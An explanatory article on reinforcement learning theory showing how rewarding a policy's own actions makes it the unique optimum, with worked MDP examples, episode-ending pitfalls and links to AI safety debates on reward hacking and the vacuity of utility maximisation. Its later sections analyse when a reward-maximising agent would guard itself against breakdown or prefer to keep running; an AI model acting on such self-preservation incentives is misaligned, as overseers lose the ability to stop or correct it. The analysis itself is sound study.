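# Rewarding a policy's own actions so that it becomes uniquely optimal

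## What makes a policy optimal, and what makes it the only optimal one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually a designer writes the reward first, and a learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. But a designer can also start with any fixed way of acting, however pointless, and then write a reward that makes it the best. This is easy to do, so saying that a system maximises some reward may be true of every system and therefore uninformative. Whether that worry is right depends partly on whether "best" means that no other behaviour does better or that every other behaviour does worse.

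### The model and a small example

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. It is deterministic if in every state one action has probability 1.

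The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward of 1 counts fully now, half at the next step and a quarter at the step after that, so a steady reward of 1 adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=2$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the same sum for a start in state $s$. The advantage compares two plans: take action $a$ once and follow $\pi$ from then on, or follow $\pi$ at once. In symbols,

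$$A^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s).$$

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study what goes wrong when an agent optimises an imperfect reward, and one of their examples is small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, where action $a$ always leads to state $a$. The agent starts in each state with probability ½, and $\gamma=0.5$. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are four. In their notation, $\pi_{ij}$ takes action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1, so $\pi_{00}$ always goes to state 0, $\pi_{11}$ always goes to state 1, $\pi_{01}$ always stays where it is, and $\pi_{10}$ always switches.

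Suppose the reward is 1 for each step the agent spends in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. The values of "always switch" satisfy $V(0)=\tfrac12V(1)$ and $V(1)=1+\tfrac12V(0)$, so $V(0)=\tfrac23$ and $V(1)=\tfrac43$. The values of the other three policies are quick to compute.

| Policy | Value from state 0 | Value from state 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 ($\pi_{00}$) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
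| Always stay ($\pi_{01}$) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always switch ($\pi_{10}$) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| Always go to 1 ($\pi_{11}$) | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |

A policy can be improved wherever an action has a positive advantage. Under "always stay", state 0 has value 0. An agent that moved from there to state 1 and then stayed would get $0+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1$, so action 1 has an advantage of +1 and "always stay" cannot be optimal. Under "always go to 1", the deviating action has an advantage of −½ in both states.

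### Weak and strict optimality

A policy is weakly optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state, though others may match its value from every state. It is strictly, or uniquely, optimal if it is weakly optimal and every other policy has a lower value from at least one state.

Comparing a policy with every possible rival sounds laborious, but an identity reduces the job to checking advantages. Follow some other policy $\pi'$ from state $s$ and add up the advantages, measured against $\pi$, of the actions it takes. Each value term $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the $-V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ of the next step, and only the first survives:

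$$V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If no action has a positive advantage, the right-hand side is never positive and $\pi$ is weakly optimal. Conversely, if some action has a positive advantage in some state, always taking that action there gives a higher value from that state than $\pi$ does, so $\pi$ is not optimal. A deterministic policy is strictly optimal exactly when every action other than its own has a negative advantage in every state. Any policy that deviates from it in some state then has a lower value starting from that state. An action with an advantage of exactly zero creates a tie, because switching to it leaves the value of every state unchanged.

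Some policies can tie for optimal while others fall short. If the reward is 1 for moving from state 0 to state 1, 1/3 for staying in state 1, and 0 otherwise, then "always switch" and "always go to 1" have the same values, 4/3 from state 0 and 2/3 from state 1. The other two deterministic policies are not optimal. The tie requires the reward for staying in state 1 to be exactly 1/3. If it is slightly larger, "always go to 1" is the only optimal policy, and if it is slightly smaller, "always switch" is.

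The phrase "in every state" matters because no reward can give different returns to two policies that differ only in states neither of them reaches. For example, if the agent always began in state 0, "always go to 0" and "always stay" would produce the same history, an endless sequence of zeros, and so the same return. Skalse and colleagues make the general point with visit counts, the discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. The return depends on the policy only through these counts, and changing the policy at a state it never reaches leaves them unchanged. Unless the text notes otherwise, uniqueness here therefore means uniqueness at every state, including states that the policy would never reach by itself. The distinction makes no difference in the two-state example, because the agent may start in either state and a loss from either start lowers the return.

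### The reward that every policy maximises

Now let the reward be 1 whatever the agent does. Every policy has value 2 from both states and every advantage is zero, so all policies are weakly optimal, including "always go to 0", "always go to 1", "always stay", "always switch" and any policy that randomises. More generally, a constant reward $c$ gives every policy the value $c/(1-\gamma)$ in any MDP. Any behaviour therefore maximises some reward, and we can write down such a reward without knowing the behaviour.

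Skalse and colleagues call a reward trivial on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same return. Such a reward can still differ between transitions. In the two-state example, let the reward be 0 for staying in state 0, 1 for moving from 0 to 1, −2 for moving from 1 to 0, and −1 for staying in state 1. The value from state 0 is 0 and the value from state 1 is −2 under every policy, because later negative rewards cancel the reward for entering state 1. This is an example of shaping, which adds the term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, for some function $\Phi$ of states, and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Here $\Phi(0)=0$, $\Phi(1)=2$, and the reward before shaping is zero everywhere.

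Skalse and colleagues also find that in this example any reward that gives three of the deterministic policies equal returns must give the fourth the same return. The visit counts explain it. "Always go to 0" takes action 0 in state 0 a discounted 1.5 times and in state 1 a discounted 0.5 times, and "always go to 1" is its mirror image. "Always stay" spends one discounted visit on staying in each state, and "always switch" spends one on leaving each. Weighting these counts shows that for every reward

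$$2J(\pi_{00})+2J(\pi_{11})=3J(\pi_{01})+J(\pi_{10}),$$

and if any three of the returns are equal, the equation fixes the fourth. (In the table above, both sides come to 4.) Among the deterministic policies, then, a reward can leave one, two or all four at the top, but never exactly three.

### Rewards as explanations

The constant reward first caused trouble in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to find the reward that an agent is maximising, given its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted such rewards both for teaching machines by demonstration and for working out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the large size of this set as a key issue, which they called degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability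 in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about the optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Write $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, $P_\pi(s)$ for its row at state $s$, and $P_a(s)$ for the corresponding row when the agent takes some other action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when

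$$\big(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s)\big)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

for every state and every alternative action. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is just the list of the policy's values, so the inequality requires that the policy's own action lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those the alternative leads to. Multiply by $-\gamma$ and it is the advantage condition again. $R=0$ satisfies it for every policy, and Komanduru and Honorio dismiss that solution as of no practical use, since it makes every other policy optimal as well. Their remedy is to ask for strict inequality. A reward that satisfies the strict version can be scaled up until every left-hand side is at least 1, and zero fails that test at once.

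Ng and Russell's less strict remedy was to choose, from the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the one that sets it apart most from the alternatives. They formulated this as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Newer work has the same difficulty. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes picking the reward that maximises the gap between the expert's policy and a deliberately bad one, such as a policy that chooses its actions uniformly at random. A positive gap rules out the constant reward but doesn't guarantee a unique optimum. Under the reward with the carefully chosen 1/3, "always go to 1" has a return of 1 and the uniformly random policy has 2/3, but "always switch" also has a return of 1.

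Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that many papers cite the constant reward to show that inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, as if this were true of every way of setting up the problem. They analyse only objectives that have a single best policy for every reward. This excludes the ordinary return but includes an objective that also rewards randomness, under which a constant reward no longer explains all behaviour.

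Ties also make it harder to predict what an agent will do, because the reward alone does not determine which of the tied policies an optimiser will find. A tiny change in the reward can also reverse the optimal behaviour. If we add 0.001 to the constant reward for each step in state 1, "always go to 1" becomes the only optimum, and if we subtract 0.001 instead, "always go to 0" does. By contrast, under the reward that gives 1 for each step in state 1, "always go to 1" remains the only optimum as long as each of the four entries in the reward table changes by less than 1/6. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) builds a theory of failures in large language models on this kind of sensitivity, and traces much of their brittleness to situations in which several actions are equally optimal, as when a reasoning problem has more than one valid solution path. How much of the observed misbehaviour this explains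 is an empirical question.

### The vacuity claim

If every policy is optimal for some reward, then saying "this system maximises some reward" excludes no behaviour. The best-known form of this vacuity claim in AI safety is Rohin Shah's 2018 reply to an argument about superintelligent machines. According to that argument, such a machine would make coherent choices, coherent choices look like the maximisation of expected utility (a score for outcomes, averaged over their probabilities), and maximisers of expected utility are dangerous. Shah replied that the middle step is empty because any behaviour looks like the maximisation of some expected utility. Given an agent's complete policy, one can define a utility that is 1 whenever the agent takes the action its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this utility perfectly, and even a robot that only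 twitches maximises a utility defined this way. Looking like a maximiser therefore does not show that a system has goals in any worrying sense, though critics dispute how much this weakens the original argument.

Shah pointed to an earlier construction of the same kind. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to show that a suitable reward for a well-behaved agent exists. Let $H$ be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. The agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to $H$. They argued that if $H$ is not empty, every optimal policy stays inside it with probability 1. They treated whether anyone could learn such a reward from a reasonable amount of data as a separate question. However, if $H$ contains many histories, the policies that produce them can all be optimal.

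The constant reward supports the vacuity claim only trivially, because it makes "always stay" optimal by making every other policy optimal too. Someone may fairly object that they took "maximises a reward" to mean something more selective. Shah's utility is already more selective, since it rewards only the policy's own actions. Suppose, then, that a reward explains a policy only if that policy maximises it and no other policy does. Does every policy still have such a reward?

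## How does paying 1 for the policy's own action make it the only optimum?

Every deterministic policy has such a reward, and it fits on one line. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that the policy takes in state $s$. The indicator reward is

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is Shah's utility with the current state in place of the whole history. It works in any MDP whose episodes never end, and the proof takes three steps. (Policies that randomise are a different matter, which the next section takes up.)

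### The proof

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its value from every state is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. The transition probabilities affect which states the agent visits, but it receives the same reward in all of them.

Second, the cost of a deviation. Suppose the agent takes some other action $a$ once and then goes back to following $\pi$. It earns 0 now and lands in some next state, and whichever state that is, the rest is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. The advantage of the deviating action is therefore

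$$A^\pi(s,a)=0+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=-1.$$

The transition probabilities cancel because every next state has the same value. The discount factor cancels too, so a deviation lowers the return by exactly 1 in every state of every such MDP.

Third, every action other than the policy's own now has a negative advantage in every state, which is the condition for strict optimality.

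The identity from the previous section, which adds up advantages along the path of a rival policy $\pi'$, also gives the size of the loss:

$$V^{\pi'}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\text{discounted number of deviations from }\pi\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ remains the only optimum when we allow policies that randomise or depend on history. A deterministic policy loses at least 1 in return starting from any state where it deviates from $\pi$. A policy that takes $\pi$'s action with probability 0.99 at each step, and deviates otherwise, loses $0.01/(1-\gamma)$. Moving that probability closer to 1 makes the loss as small as we like, so strict optimality doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between $\pi$ and every other policy.

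For "always switch" in the two-state example, the indicator reward is 1 for moving to the other state and 0 for staying put. With $\gamma=0.5$ and both starts equally likely, the returns are:

| Policy | Value from state 0 | Value from state 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always go to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always go to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Always go to 0" earns 1 if it starts in state 1, because its first move is a switch and it never switches again.

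### Why the agent doesn't need to plan

The best action in each state is still $\pi(s)$ when $\gamma=0$ and only the next reward counts. An agent that looks a thousand steps ahead picks the same actions as one that doesn't look ahead, and neither has to know which states its actions lead to. The problem is therefore closer to classification than to planning, since the agent only has to find the one rewarded action in each state.

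A more general recipe shows how special this is. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks how much an observer could learn about the transition probabilities of an MDP from optimal actions alone. The proofs there use a reward that makes every action optimal while giving the states any values $v(s)$ one likes:

$$r_v(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

The reward cancels any gain from moving to a better state, so every action is equally good. In the previous section's terms, it is a zero reward shaped with $\Phi=-v$. If we then subtract 1 whenever the agent takes an action other than $\pi(s)$, the policy's values are still $v$, but every other action has an advantage of −1, so $\pi$ is the only optimum. Infinitely many rewards therefore make $\pi$ the only optimum, one for each choice of $v$ and many more if the penalties vary.

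Writing down one of these rewards generally requires knowing the transition probabilities, since they appear in the formula. They disappear if $v$ is the same in every state. The indicator reward is the case $v=1/(1-\gamma)$, so one can write it knowing only the environment's states and actions. Under this reward, the optimal actions are the same for every set of transition probabilities, so an observer learns nothing about those probabilities by watching them. This is the extreme case, but Batra finds that even the optimal actions for every possible reward $R(s,a)$ do not completely determine the transition probabilities.

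### How large an error the reward can absorb

Unlike the constant reward, the indicator reward tolerates sizeable errors. Suppose each entry of the reward table changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy's own actions now pay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so its value in every state lies between $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, a deviating action pays $\varepsilon$ at once and leads to the best states, while the policy's own path goes through the worst ones. The advantage of deviating is then at most

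$$\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma(1+\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}=-1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is negative as long as $\varepsilon<(1-\gamma)/2$, so the policy remains the only optimum under any change smaller than 0.05 per entry at $\gamma=0.9$, or 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The margin shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, even though a deviation still loses 1 in reward. That loss happens once, whereas a small difference in reward between two states can recur at every later step and add up over a long horizon.

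No better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the MDP. In the two-state example the formula gives ¼, and "always stay" stops being the only optimum at exactly that size of change. If the reward for staying in state 0 falls by ¼, and the rewards for staying in state 1 and for moving there from state 0 both rise by ¼, then staying in state 0 is worth $0.75\times2=1.5$ and moving to state 1 is also worth $0.25+0.5\times2.5=1.5$. Other policies tolerate larger changes. "Always switch" remains the only optimum for changes up to ½, because it always passes through both states, so an agent can't gain by moving to the one with higher rewards.

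The previous section gave "always go to 1" a different reward, 1 for each step in state 1, and found a margin of 1/6. The policy's indicator reward has a margin of 1/3, twice as large, because shaping with $\Phi(s)=s$ turns the reward for being in state 1 into exactly half the indicator reward. Margins scale with the reward, so a reward of 100 for the right action instead of 1 makes the margin 100 times as large. The figures above are therefore meaningful only relative to a reward of 1.

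### Paying 0 and −1 instead, and episodes that end

Skalse and colleagues prove the same result using a reward of 0 when the agent takes an action that the policy might take and −1 otherwise. They observe that a deterministic policy is then the only optimum. For a deterministic policy, this reward is the indicator reward minus 1. If the process runs forever, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal.

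But many tasks end, as when a game finishes or a robot falls over and the experimenter resets it. The usual way to represent this in an MDP is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and can never leave, and where every reward is 0. The proof for the indicator reward relies on every next state having value $1/(1-\gamma)$. The absorbing state has value 0, so the proof no longer holds.

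A small example with two states, A and B, shows how badly this can go wrong. In A the agent can quit, which ends the episode, or go to B. In B it can quit or loop back to B. The policy $\pi$ quits in A and loops forever in B. The table gives the value of taking each action once and then following $\pi$, with $\gamma=0.9$. In the third row, every reward is lower by another 1.

| Pay for $\pi$'s action / any other | Quit in A ($\pi$) | Go to B (deviation) | Loop in B ($\pi$) | Quit in B (deviation) |
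|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 / −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 / −2 | −1 | −11 | −10 | −2 |

Under the indicator reward, an agent that quits in A collects a single 1. An agent that disobeys and goes to B gives up that 1, but can then obey forever and collect $0.9\times10=9$. So $\pi$ is not optimal. Deviating is better whenever $\gamma/(1-\gamma)>1$, or $\gamma>\tfrac12$. An agent that looked only one step ahead would quit, as $\pi$ prescribes.

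Under the 0/−1 reward, the policy is again the only optimum. Following it has value 0 from every state, the same as the absorbing state, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode earlier or later. Each deviation gives a reward of −1, whenever it happens, and later rewards can't offset it because none are positive. The argument needs no assumption about how or when episodes end. It works even without discounting, where an agent that followed the policy forever would collect an infinite total under the indicator reward. The error margin of $(1-\gamma)/2$ also carries over, as long as the reward in the absorbing state is exactly 0.

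The third row shows the opposite failure. Obeying now earns −1 per step, so an agent in B does better by disobeying once and quitting, for a total of −2, than by looping forever, for a total of −10. The outcome depends on whether the policy's own action earns the same reward as the absorbing state, and has little to do with the sign of the rewards. If the policy's own action earns $c$ and every other action earns $c-1$, the policy in this example is the only optimum for any $c$ between −1/9 and 1/9, and outside that range it fails in one of these two ways.

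Giving a reward of 1 per step forever in the absorbing state also repairs the indicator reward. Quitting in A is then worth $1+9=10$ and going to B is worth 9, so a deviation again lowers the return by exactly 1.

### The same bias in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations, ran into this problem in practice. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Its output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with that estimate. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the common formulas for this reward favour longer or shorter episodes, regardless of what the expert did. The formula $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so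 it encourages the learner to prolong the episode, while $\log D$ is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end it sooner.

Their illustration is a small MDP with states 1 and 2 and a goal. The expert moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner can also step back from 2 to 1. Since the expert never steps back, a fully trained discriminator pays roughly 0 for it. Kostrikov and colleagues compare the expert's route with one that steps back once before going on to the goal. For the expert's route to earn more, the rewards must satisfy

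$$r(1\to2)<\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,r(2\to\text{goal}).$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the fraction is about 0.02, so the reward for reaching the goal would have to be about fifty times the reward for the step before it. The discriminator's actual rewards in their example are about 0.3 and 0.48.

The indicator reward for the expert's policy gives 1 for both steps, so it violates the condition too. From state 1, the expert's route earns $1+0.99=1.99$. An agent that moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever earns 1 on every second step, for a total of $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx50$. This is about 25 times as much, even though the agent departs from the expert's policy on half its steps. So a reward that exactly matches the expert's choices can have an optimal policy that never reaches the goal.

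The experiments show how strong the effect can be. In the Hopper task, a simulated hopping robot is scored partly on staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that it gave 0.5 for every pair. The learner then received the same positive reward whatever it did, and it had no demonstrations to learn from. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a program trained to copy demonstrations. Each episode ended when the robot fell, so the learner collected more reward by staying upright. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captured anything about the expert.

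A simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible gave the reverse result. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, the learner failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by giving the discriminator information about when an episode had ended and learning a reward for the absorbing state as well, after which the learner imitated the demonstrations quickly. This is the same fix as giving a reward of 1 per step after the end in the example with A and B, except that the learner estimates the amount from data.

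Their rewards change throughout training, so they are not indicator rewards, and they can fail in more than one way. A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but early in training most rewards are negative because the discriminator can easily identify the unskilled learner. The learner often ends its episodes early to avoid these rewards. This is the third row of the table, where even obeying earns a negative reward and quitting prevents further losses.

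### Losing all later reward after one deviation

A co-author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* raised the same difficulty in a reply correcting Shah's argument. Shah's utility depends on each action separately, whereas the paper's reward depends on whether the whole history belongs to $H$. A single wrong action puts the history outside $H$ for good, so the agent should earn 0 at every later step. Otherwise, the co-author warned, the agent might deviate to collect more reward later, for instance by avoiding a terminal state. Shah agreed and explained that he had assumed a process without terminal states, where he thought either version would work.

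Both of them were right. Suppose the policy in the two-state example is "always switch", and an agent starts in state 0, stays there once by mistake, and switches from then on. Shah's version gives the agent $0+0.5\times2=1$ and the stricter version gives it 0. Following the policy from the start is worth 2 under both versions, so it is still the better choice without the correction. The correction is essential in the example with A and B, where quitting is worth 1 and going from A to B is worth 9 under Shah's version but 0 under the stricter one.

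The stricter version works for any MDP, whether or not its episodes end. Until the first deviation, the agent receives the same reward as the policy would. At the deviation it receives 0 instead of 1, and it receives 0 at every later step, so its return is lower than the policy's.

Shah's version fails only when following the policy can end the episode and some deviation leads to a state from which the agent can go on obeying for longer. If the policy never ends the episode, obeying is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a deviation is worth at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 less. If every episode lasts the same number of steps regardless of what the agent does, a deviation can't add steps, so it again lowers the return by 1.

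The corrected reward depends on whether the agent has ever deviated, so it is no longer a function of the current state and action alone, unless the state includes a marker that records the first deviation. After a deviation, every action earns a reward of 0 forever, so all behaviour is equally good. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal only along histories without a deviation, and an agent that has deviated has no reason to return to it.

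The 0/−1 reward avoids both problems. It depends only on the current state and action, works when episodes end, and still favours the policy's own action after any number of mistakes. Skalse and colleagues present it as a counterpart to the construction with $H$, for policies and rewards that don't depend on history.

The construction with $H$ also leaves some of the survival bias in place when $H$ contains more than one kind of behaviour. Suppose a user is equally happy for the agent to stop after finishing a task or to carry on with something harmless. Both histories belong to $H$, but an agent that carries on collects the reward more often. The optimal policy therefore stays inside $H$, as the paper claims, but favours the histories in which the agent keeps running.

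### Would a twitching agent defend itself?

One reader objected that Shah's twitching robot could still be dangerous, because a robot that maximises its future twitching has to stay in working order and might gather resources to do so. Shah accepted that a superintelligent machine trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but he had in mind motors connected to a random number generator. If that robot breaks down, he said, the utility function it maximises must have assigned 1 to breaking down at that moment.

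The disagreement is about endings again, and a toy model makes it concrete. Suppose that at each step the working robot can twitch, which carries a 10% risk of breaking it for good, or guard itself, which takes one step and removes the risk for ever. The policy is to twitch whenever the robot works. At $\gamma=0.9$, the values of twitching throughout and of guarding first and then twitching are:

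| Reward | Twitch | Guard first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per twitch, 0 for guarding, 0 once broken | 5.26 | 9 |
| 1 per twitch, 0 for guarding, 1 per step once broken | 10 | 9 |
| 0 per twitch, −1 for guarding, 0 once broken | 0 | −1 |
| 1 per twitch until the first deviation, then 0 for ever | 5.26 | 0 |

The objection is correct about the first reward. Under it, a broken robot stops receiving reward, so guarding is worthwhile whenever the risk of breaking exceeds about 1.2% per step. Under the other three rewards, the robot does best to twitch and accept the risk. Shah's reply corresponds to the second row, where a broken robot still receives the full reward because the only thing it can do is also what the policy does in that situation.

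*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah's conclusion and describes a goal-directed AI as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that maximises the first reward fits this description, because it favours futures with many twitches and gives up a twitch now to bring them about. But its best policy is to guard itself, so the first reward doesn't explain the behaviour of a robot that only twitches. The rewards that do explain that behaviour give the robot no reason to guard itself.

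## Why can no ordinary reward single out a policy that randomises?

Take an MDP with one state and two actions, and a policy that tosses a fair coin between them at every step. Let the actions pay $r_1$ and $r_2$. A policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ has the return

$$J(p)=\frac{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2}{1-\gamma}.$$

The expected reward is a straight line when plotted against $p$. If $r_1$ is larger, the only optimal choice is $p=1$, and if $r_2$ is larger, it is $p=0$. The coin-tossing policy, like any other with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, but then the line is flat and every policy is optimal.

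The indicator reward doesn't work for a randomising policy, because there is no single action to reward. Rewarding each action with its own probability also fails, because always taking the most likely action can give a higher reward than following the policy. For example, if a policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, following it gives an expected reward of $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$ per step, but always taking the first action gives 0.5.

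### Every action the policy uses must be equally good

The argument carries over to any MDP. A policy's value in a state is the average of what its actions are worth there, weighted by their probabilities, so its advantages average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)=0.$$

If $\pi$ is optimal, no advantage is positive. The advantages also average to zero under $\pi$ in each state, so every action that $\pi$ takes with positive probability has an advantage of zero. For any other policy that uses only those actions, in whatever proportions, the advantages add up to zero along every path. By the identity from the first section, that policy has the same value as $\pi$ from every state.

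The number of tied policies grows quickly with the number of states in which $\pi$ randomises. If $\pi$ randomises between two actions in each of ten states, then $2^{10}=1024$ deterministic policies tie with it, as does every policy that randomises among the same actions. A full-support policy, which gives every action a positive probability in every state, ties with every policy. The only rewards that make it optimal are the constant reward and its shaped versions, which make every policy optimal, so saying that a full-support policy maximises some reward does not distinguish it from any other policy.

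Making the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, since one can treat each history as a state and repeat the argument. What the state includes does matter, however. If the state of Shah's twitching robot includes the latest output of its random number generator, the robot's policy is deterministic and the indicator reward singles it out. If the state omits that output, the robot chooses among several twitches at random, and any reward it maximises is also maximised by a robot that always makes the same one of those twitches.

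### Rewarding the support of the policy

Skalse and colleagues use a reward of −1 for actions that the policy never takes and 0 for all others. This reward can be applied to a policy that randomises, and it makes that policy optimal. But it also makes optimal every other policy that stays within the given policy's support, the set of actions to which it gives positive probability.

Suppose there is one state with three actions, A, B and C, and the given policy takes A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time and C never. The reward is then 0 for A and B, and −1 for C. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that takes C with probability $q$ has a return of $-10q$.

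| Probabilities of A, B, C | Return |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 (the given policy) | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −10 |

This reward rules out C but does not specify the 70/30 split. No other reward could specify it either, because the given policy is optimal only if A and B earn the same reward.

A reward based on the support is also sensitive to very rare actions. If the given policy took C once in a million steps, its support would include all three actions, every reward would be 0, and a policy that always took C would tie with it.

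### The geometry of visit frequencies

Geometry gives a second proof, and it will help to explain the exceptions below. Multiply the visit counts from the first section by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1. The result is a discounted frequency $\eta(s,a)$ for each action in each state. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the frequencies of every policy satisfy

$$\sum_a \eta(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s|s',a')\,\eta(s',a').$$

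These equations hold because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there from some state. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations are the frequencies of some policy. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) rely on both facts in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, which studies how one party can steer another by adding to its rewards.

Linear equations and inequalities like these cut out a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. In two dimensions it is a polygon, and the general name is a polytope. In the running two-state example, with $\gamma=0.5$, the frequencies are:

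| Policy | Stay in 0 | Move 0 to 1 | Move 1 to 0 | Stay in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two equations constrain the four frequencies and leave two free, so the polytope is a flat, four-sided figure. The four deterministic policies are at its corners, in the order of the table, and neighbouring corners differ in the action for one state. The coin-tossing policy lies inside the figure.

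The return is the sum of $R(s,a)\,\eta(s,a)$ over all states and actions, divided by $1-\gamma$, so it is linear in the frequencies. We can picture it as the height of a flat board lying over the figure. If the board tilts, it is highest either at a single corner or along an entire side. A point in the middle can be among the highest only if the whole board is level, in which case every point is equally high.

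In any number of dimensions, a point that isn't a corner lies strictly between two other points of the polytope. Its return is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them has a return at least as high, which means only a corner can be the unique maximum.

The remaining step is to show that the corners are the deterministic policies. Every deterministic policy is at a corner because the indicator reward makes it the only optimum. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves this for processes that can end, where the "cemetery" is the absorbing state. A policy that randomises between two actions in some state it visits is not at a corner, because its frequencies lie between those obtained by shifting a little probability towards one action and those obtained by shifting it towards the other. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost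 Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes both results for long-run averages instead of discounted sums, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states.

Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, show that when two policies differ in a single state, shifting the action probabilities there from one policy's to the other's moves the frequencies along a straight line, but not at a constant speed. If an agent always stays in state 1 and tosses a coin in state 0, its frequencies are two thirds of the way from those of "always stay" to those of "always go to 1", not halfway, because it gets another chance to leave state 0 at every step it spends there and never comes back.

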